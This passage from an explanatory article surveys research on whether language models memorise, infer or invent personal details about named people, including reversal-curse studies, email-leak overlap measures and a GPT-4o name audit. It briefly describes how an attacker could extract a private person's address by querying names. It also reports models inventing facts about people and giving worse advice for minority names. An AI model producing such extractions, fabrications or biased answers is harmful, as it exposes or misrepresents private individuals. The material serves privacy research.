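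The reason seems to be that a fixed order gives the model a shortcut. Before it predicts the employer, it has read a date of birth, a birthplace and a university, which together identify the person about as well as the name does. The model can learn that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who went to MIT works at Meta, without using the name. If the order changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only thing that always comes before the employer.

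Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with probes on the models' internal vectors. After training on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer about 1% of the time when placed soon after the person's name and nearly 100% of the time when placed just before the employer. With five varied biographies per person, a probe was almost always right from the first position after the name.

If ten websites copy the sentence about Marit Quenvold, the model can likewise learn to produce her address from the words "a native of Bodø, answers mail at", without using her name. Such shortcuts would explain why reworded biographies in the Hubble experiment helped only the attacker who had only a name.

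In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found something similar with invented events. They trained models either on varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts, or on structured lists of the same kinds of facts. The lists improved the models' answers least, even though the models saw them more often during training.

Too much variety can hurt when there is little training, however. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained very small models on 100 artificial facts, each shown in one or more of ten kinds of surrounding text. When a fact appeared in only one kind, some models never learned to recall it in the others, however long they trained. But greater variety made the facts slower to learn, so moderate variety worked best when training was short. Five differently worded mentions of a person, each seen once, may therefore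 be too few for a model to learn the link between the name and the fact.

Text about other people also affects whether a model ties a fact to a name. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Its accuracy on the people with one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not have this effect, so the celebrities' biographies had to resemble the other people's biographies.

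This weakens the argument that a model will reveal little about a person who appears on few pages. A model trained on many varied staff pages might learn to tie contact details to names in general, and then do so for someone with only one page. In the experiment, though, even people with one biography had a high exposure count, because training repeated the text many times.

Varied wording helped a BERT-type model much less. The model could learn facts made up of one word or of independent words, such as the parts of a date, but it had trouble with most others. When training hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the state is a better clue than the person's name, so the model learns to connect the city with the state rather than with the person. This may also have happened in Lehman and colleagues' study, where many conditions had names of several words.

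### From the fact back to the name

Varied wording does not help a model go from a fact to a name. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li gave models all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero even with five varied biographies per person and the full name in every sentence. It improved only when the training text gave some of the facts before the first mention of the name.

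In the version with the name in every sentence, the name came after some of the facts. But the model could copy it from the first sentence, so it had little need to learn it from the facts. For the same reason, a second mention of Marit Quenvold further down her page would probably do little to tie her hometown back to her name.

The order of the parts within a single fact can matter too. Some models gave a person's full date of birth correctly but failed when asked only for the year, because in training the year had always followed the month and day. A model can therefore fail a test for one part of a detail and still leak the whole detail.

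Berglund and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name from each pair, it named the child 33% of the time. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because they kept only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. But the older Llama-1 models, which had no training to withhold personal information, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

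The success rate was well above zero, presumably because many web pages mention a celebrity's parent first. Text about a private person is less likely to exist in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute the reversal curse to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up often and most come up rarely, so even a huge collection of text contains many facts in only one order. Their remedy is to train the model on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact.

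Smaller changes can also help a model answer reverse questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These sentences contain no information about who is related to whom, yet a 1-billion-parameter model then answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, up from almost none. Coda-Forno and colleagues put a copy of each text with some words blanked out in front of the original, which raised a left-to-right model's accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities from near 0% to 45%. A developer who made such a change to improve a model's general knowledge might also make it better at identifying people from their details.

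The failure also applies only to facts stored in the weights. If the page about Marit Quenvold is in the prompt, for instance because a chatbot found it in a web search, a model can easily say whose address heron52@example.org is. An attacker who has a list of Bodø's residents but not the page can avoid the reverse question by asking for each resident's address until heron52 comes up. This works only if the model can produce her address from her name.

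## Correct answers that need no memory of the person

A language model can say true things about Marit Quenvold even if none of its training text was about her. Her surname suggests her nationality, and her first name suggests that she is a woman and, because names go in and out of fashion, roughly when she was born. If someone adds that she works for the Nordvind sailing club, the model may also produce her work email address, since many organisations build addresses from names.

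A model can answer correctly about a person whose name it never saw and still have memorised nothing about them, because memorising means taking something from text about that person. Hubble models that never saw the invented biographies could often infer a nationality from a name, and a simple rule could construct many of the Enron email addresses without a language model.

### Would the answer change without her records?

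One can separate inference from memorisation by applying the idea of counterfactual memorisation to a person instead of a document. The test is whether the answer would be less probable if the model had trained without any record about her, named or not. Memory and inference can both contribute to the same answer. If the answer "Bodø" has a probability of 0.6 with her page in the training text and 0.1 without it, the page accounts for 0.5 and general patterns for 0.1.

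A correct answer about a person doesn't show how the model produced it. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible sources: a specific record about the person, cues in the context, indirect identifiers that the model combined, and frequencies in the population. Removing the person's records would eliminate an answer that came from a specific record or combined identifiers, but not one that came from cues or population frequencies.

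An easier way to approximate this test is to compare people in the training text with similar people outside it, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with patients.

### Email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues tested whether apparent leaks of contact details were really guesses from the prompt. They used three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a public web collection. They took about 48,800 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number from mC4, in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and checked whether its output contained that address or number.

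They also measured how much of the target $s$ was already visible in the prompt $p$:

$$\text{overlap}(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}.$$

The measure ignores punctuation and capital letters. For an email address, it treats the username and the domain (without its ending) separately and averages the two results, weighted by length.

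Suppose the prompt contains only "Marit Quenvold". For the address marit.quenvold@nordvind.example, the prompt contains all 13 letters of the username but shares no run longer than one letter with the 8-letter "nordvind", so the overlap is (13 + 1)/21, or 0.67. For heron52@example.org, it shares no run longer than one character with either "heron52" or "example", so the overlap is (1 + 1)/14, or 0.14.

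The largest model, mGPT3-13B, recovered 527 email addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for those it missed. The model recovered 0.23% of the phone numbers, with an average overlap of 0.85 for those it recovered and 0.18 for those it missed. In many of these cases the prompt already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed only at the end. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. The model did recover one Belarusian address with an overlap of 0, which makes that address a better candidate for memorisation than most of the others.

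If an address overlaps heavily with its owner's name, the model could have guessed it, but it might also have memorised it. To help distinguish the two, the researchers collected 16,826 more sets whose email addresses did not occur in the training text. The models recovered these at almost the same rate as the training ones at every level of overlap, so most of the recovered addresses probably required no memory of the person. A few memorised addresses could still go unnoticed, because a difference of 0.05 percentage points would hardly show on a graph but would amount to about 24 addresses.

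The models did even worse when the prompt gave the name, with or without one other contact detail, instead of the original text. mGPT3-13B produced the right email address in 0.06% of attempts over six such prompts, or 172 times. Of those 172 addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, and their usernames mostly matched the owner's name. English prompts raised the rate to 0.11%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email" in the prompt made "gmail" more probable.

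It is less clear how far these results apply to other models. The three models are old and fairly small by the standards of 2026, and the prompts contained at most 100 tokens of original text. Luo and colleagues also did not sort the addresses by how often they occurred in training. If most occurred only once or twice, we would expect a low recovery rate anyway, based on the studies of repetition. When they tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, the overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a smaller gap. In the earlier Enron experiment, 42 of the recovered addresses had usernames that fit no standard pattern, and these are hard to explain by guessing.

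The overlap measure is also of little use for facts other than contact details. "Norwegian" and "Marit Quenvold" have no pair of neighbouring letters in common, yet the name makes the nationality easy to guess. For such facts, low overlap is not evidence of memorisation, and only a comparison with people outside the training text would help detect it.

### What GPT-4o produces from a name

PPC Land (2026), an online marketing news site, reported that popular language models generate accurate personal information about ordinary users "with striking consistency". It highlighted sexual orientation, which GPT-4o got right for 82.9% of those who tested it. The figure comes from *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) by Staufer and Morehouse.

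The paper adapts a method from *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), which compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement about a person with its probabilities for false ones. The method then corrects for how probable each statement would be about an unspecified "this person". Commercial services don't reveal the probability of an arbitrary sentence, so Staufer and Morehouse asked the models to complete a cut-off word. To ask where Harry Potter lives, their tool sends "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", along with versions ending in each of 20 random two-letter fragments, each in up to five wordings. It ranks the answers mainly by how often they come up, and also by their probability.

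They first tested eight models on 50 attributes of 100 public figures. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, meaning at least 83% of the dates they selected were right. A random guess at a full date has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. Even if the fragment revealed the day of the month, the chance would be about 1 in 1,200, so the models must have learned these dates from text about the people. The commercial models also gave religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with a precision above 0.8.

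Then 303 residents of 19 EU countries tested GPT-4o on their own names, each choosing three attributes. They judged 45% of its top guesses correct. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 attributes. The table gives some of the results from Staufer and Morehouse, including how many participants had seen or put the information online. (Some percentages differ slightly from those in the paper's text.)

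| Attribute | Participants who tested it | Top guess correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

One of the 11 attributes is the number of people the participant had killed. GPT-4o got this right for seven of eight participants, presumably by answering zero. Most adults are heterosexual, so always answering "heterosexual" might do about as well as GPT-4o did on sexual orientation. GPT-4o did badly on attributes that are hard to guess, such as phone numbers and dates of birth. Two participants accepted the date of birth it gave as correct, far more than chance would give. But the method often cut dates short,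 so they may have judged only part of the date.

Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing explains everything, partly because GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the information that participants had seen or put online and only 32.2% of the rest. The table suggests that guessing could explain this gap too, since gender is usually online and easy to guess. Occupations and academic degrees were online about as often as gender, but GPT-4o rarely got them right.

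Staufer and Morehouse also point out that GPT-4o did fairly well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, where always answering "brown" would fail. But the prompts contained a hint, because one of the fragments was always the beginning of the true answer. The tool sent "eye color is bl" for a participant with blue eyes and "eye color is br" for one with brown eyes. The correction for "this person" should remove some of this advantage, though perhaps not all. Sending the same fragments with the name of someone else of the same sex and nationality could measure what remains. Staufer and Morehouse call their analysis of rare traits exploratory, since some of the groups contained only one person.

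The participants' names seem to have helped GPT-4o guess. Accuracy was 50.3% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for people who thought it did not. Whether a name was rare made little difference.

The audit therefore gives strong evidence of recall for public figures and very little for ordinary people. It included 100 invented names as a control, but invented people have no true eye colour or birthplace, so the control could measure the models' confidence but not their accuracy. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a correct answer came from text about that person or from many similar cases.

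### Subtracting the baseline guess

The result for gender shows how much a leakage figure depends on the baseline. GPT-4o gave the correct gender for 94.4% of the participants who tested it. About 62% of the whole sample was male, so always answering "male" would be right about 62% of the time. GPT-4o beat that baseline by about 32 percentage points, which looks like a large leak.

But GPT-4o also had the participants' first names. If a simple table of names and genders gave the right answer for 93% of them (an invented figure), GPT-4o's accuracy would be only 1.4 percentage points higher. With about 105 participants, the margin of error is roughly 4 points in either direction, so this difference would not be evidence of memorisation.

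The difference in success rates is not the share of people whose gender the model has memorised. Suppose the model is always right about a memorised share $m$ and guesses the rest with baseline success rate $b$. Its overall success rate is then $r = m + (1-m)b$, which gives

$$m = \frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

With $r = 0.944$ and $b = 0.93$, the estimate for $m$ is 20%. Dividing by $1 - b = 0.07$ also makes the margin of error about 14 times larger, so the true share could be from zero to about 80%. When guesses are nearly always right, the test can hardly detect memorisation. For a random phone number, $b$ is close to 0 and the success rate needs almost no correction.

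The baseline should include everything the attacker could use to guess, so the best one is usually the model's own success rate on similar people outside its training text. For example, the baseline for hospital patients that uses how common each condition is leaves out anything a name might suggest about age or sex.

### What a model does with a name seen once

When a model can neither recall nor infer an answer, it often gives one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

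The paper proves that a model fresh from pretraining should make such errors, and links their number to facts that occur once. Suppose the training text contains $N$ statements that give people's birthdays. All of them are true, and nothing about a person helps to predict the date. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of these statements that are the only one about their person. If questions about each person come up as often as in the training text, then with a probability of at least 99% the model's error rate satisfies

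$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $w$ is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. The $\delta$ here has nothing to do with differential privacy. It measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often its answers should be right.

If 20 million of 100 million such statements are the only one about their person, $\text{sr}$ is 0.2. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015. If the model is well calibrated, $\delta$ is about 0, and at least 18% of its answers will be wrong. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118, so the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

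The birthday errors come from people the model never saw. If 20% of the statements the model saw were each the only one about a person, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people it has not seen before, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The model has no information about their birthdays and can do no better than a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each one. Even a model that perfectly remembered every birthday it saw once would make these errors, so the theorem doesn't show whether a model retains the facts on Marit Quenvold's single page.

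A model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar. Pretraining discourages this because it trains the model to match text in which people who write about a birthday usually give a date. Later training can teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks undermine this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar bound without questions or "I don't know" answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested experimentally how a model's error rate relates to the share of facts that occur once, and found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. A developer therefore can't calculate a model's exact error rate from that share.

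If a model has retained little of Marit Quenvold's page, its answer about her will probably resemble the one it would give for any similar name. Staufer cites earlier work in which models grouped rarely mentioned people together, which limited the models' ability to reproduce details about individuals. If asked for Quenvold's hometown, such a model might answer Oslo, because many more Norwegians in its training text come from there.

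### How a model signals that a name is familiar

Whether a chatbot guesses or declines to answer seems to depend partly on an internal signal of familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

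In the middle layers, the researchers found one component that was active almost only for known items and another that was active almost only for unknown ones, such as the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". When they strengthened the unknown-item component in the smaller chat model, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. When they removed that component's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-item component could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

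*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a "known entities" signal switches this default off. The signal is active for the basketball player Michael Jordan but not for an unknown person named Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated it artificially, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

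The same thing can happen without any intervention when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, a particular risk for people whose names occur only a few times. If Marit Quenvold's name appears in 38 sailing results, it might be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, and the model could then invent an address because it can't produce the real one. A name the model never saw might be safer in this respect, though neither study tested private people's names at controlled exposure counts.

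These signals are also not a reliable test of whether a name was in the training text. Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by correct answers, so an unseen item could count as known after a few lucky guesses, and a name the model saw once but did not retain could count as unknown. The unknown signal was more often active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected, but songs are a much easier case than private people who appear on one page.

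### Harm from lucky and false answers

A correct guess can harm a person as much as a memorised fact. If Marit Quenvold's employer reads in a chatbot's answer that she is gay, and this is true, the answer has exposed her, whether it came from a web page or from chance. The employer can't tell which and may act on it either way.

A false answer can also harm the person it describes, especially if the model repeats it to everyone who asks. That person could lose a job over an invented criminal conviction and might never learn why. Staufer and Morehouse therefore recommend that the law treat consistent outputs about a named person as personal data even when they are wrong. Their participants considered only 4% of the outputs they saw to be privacy violations, but few had chosen to test sensitive attributes such as medical conditions. Even so, 72% of participants wanted to be able to have models'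 outputs about them erased or corrected.

A model can harm a person even when it states no fact about them. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about a named person and changed only the name. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for names associated with Black women.

Neither deleting her records nor using differential privacy would prevent this kind of harm, because the output doesn't depend on her records. A developer would have to change how the model responds, for example by training it to decline questions about the private lives of people it has no information about.
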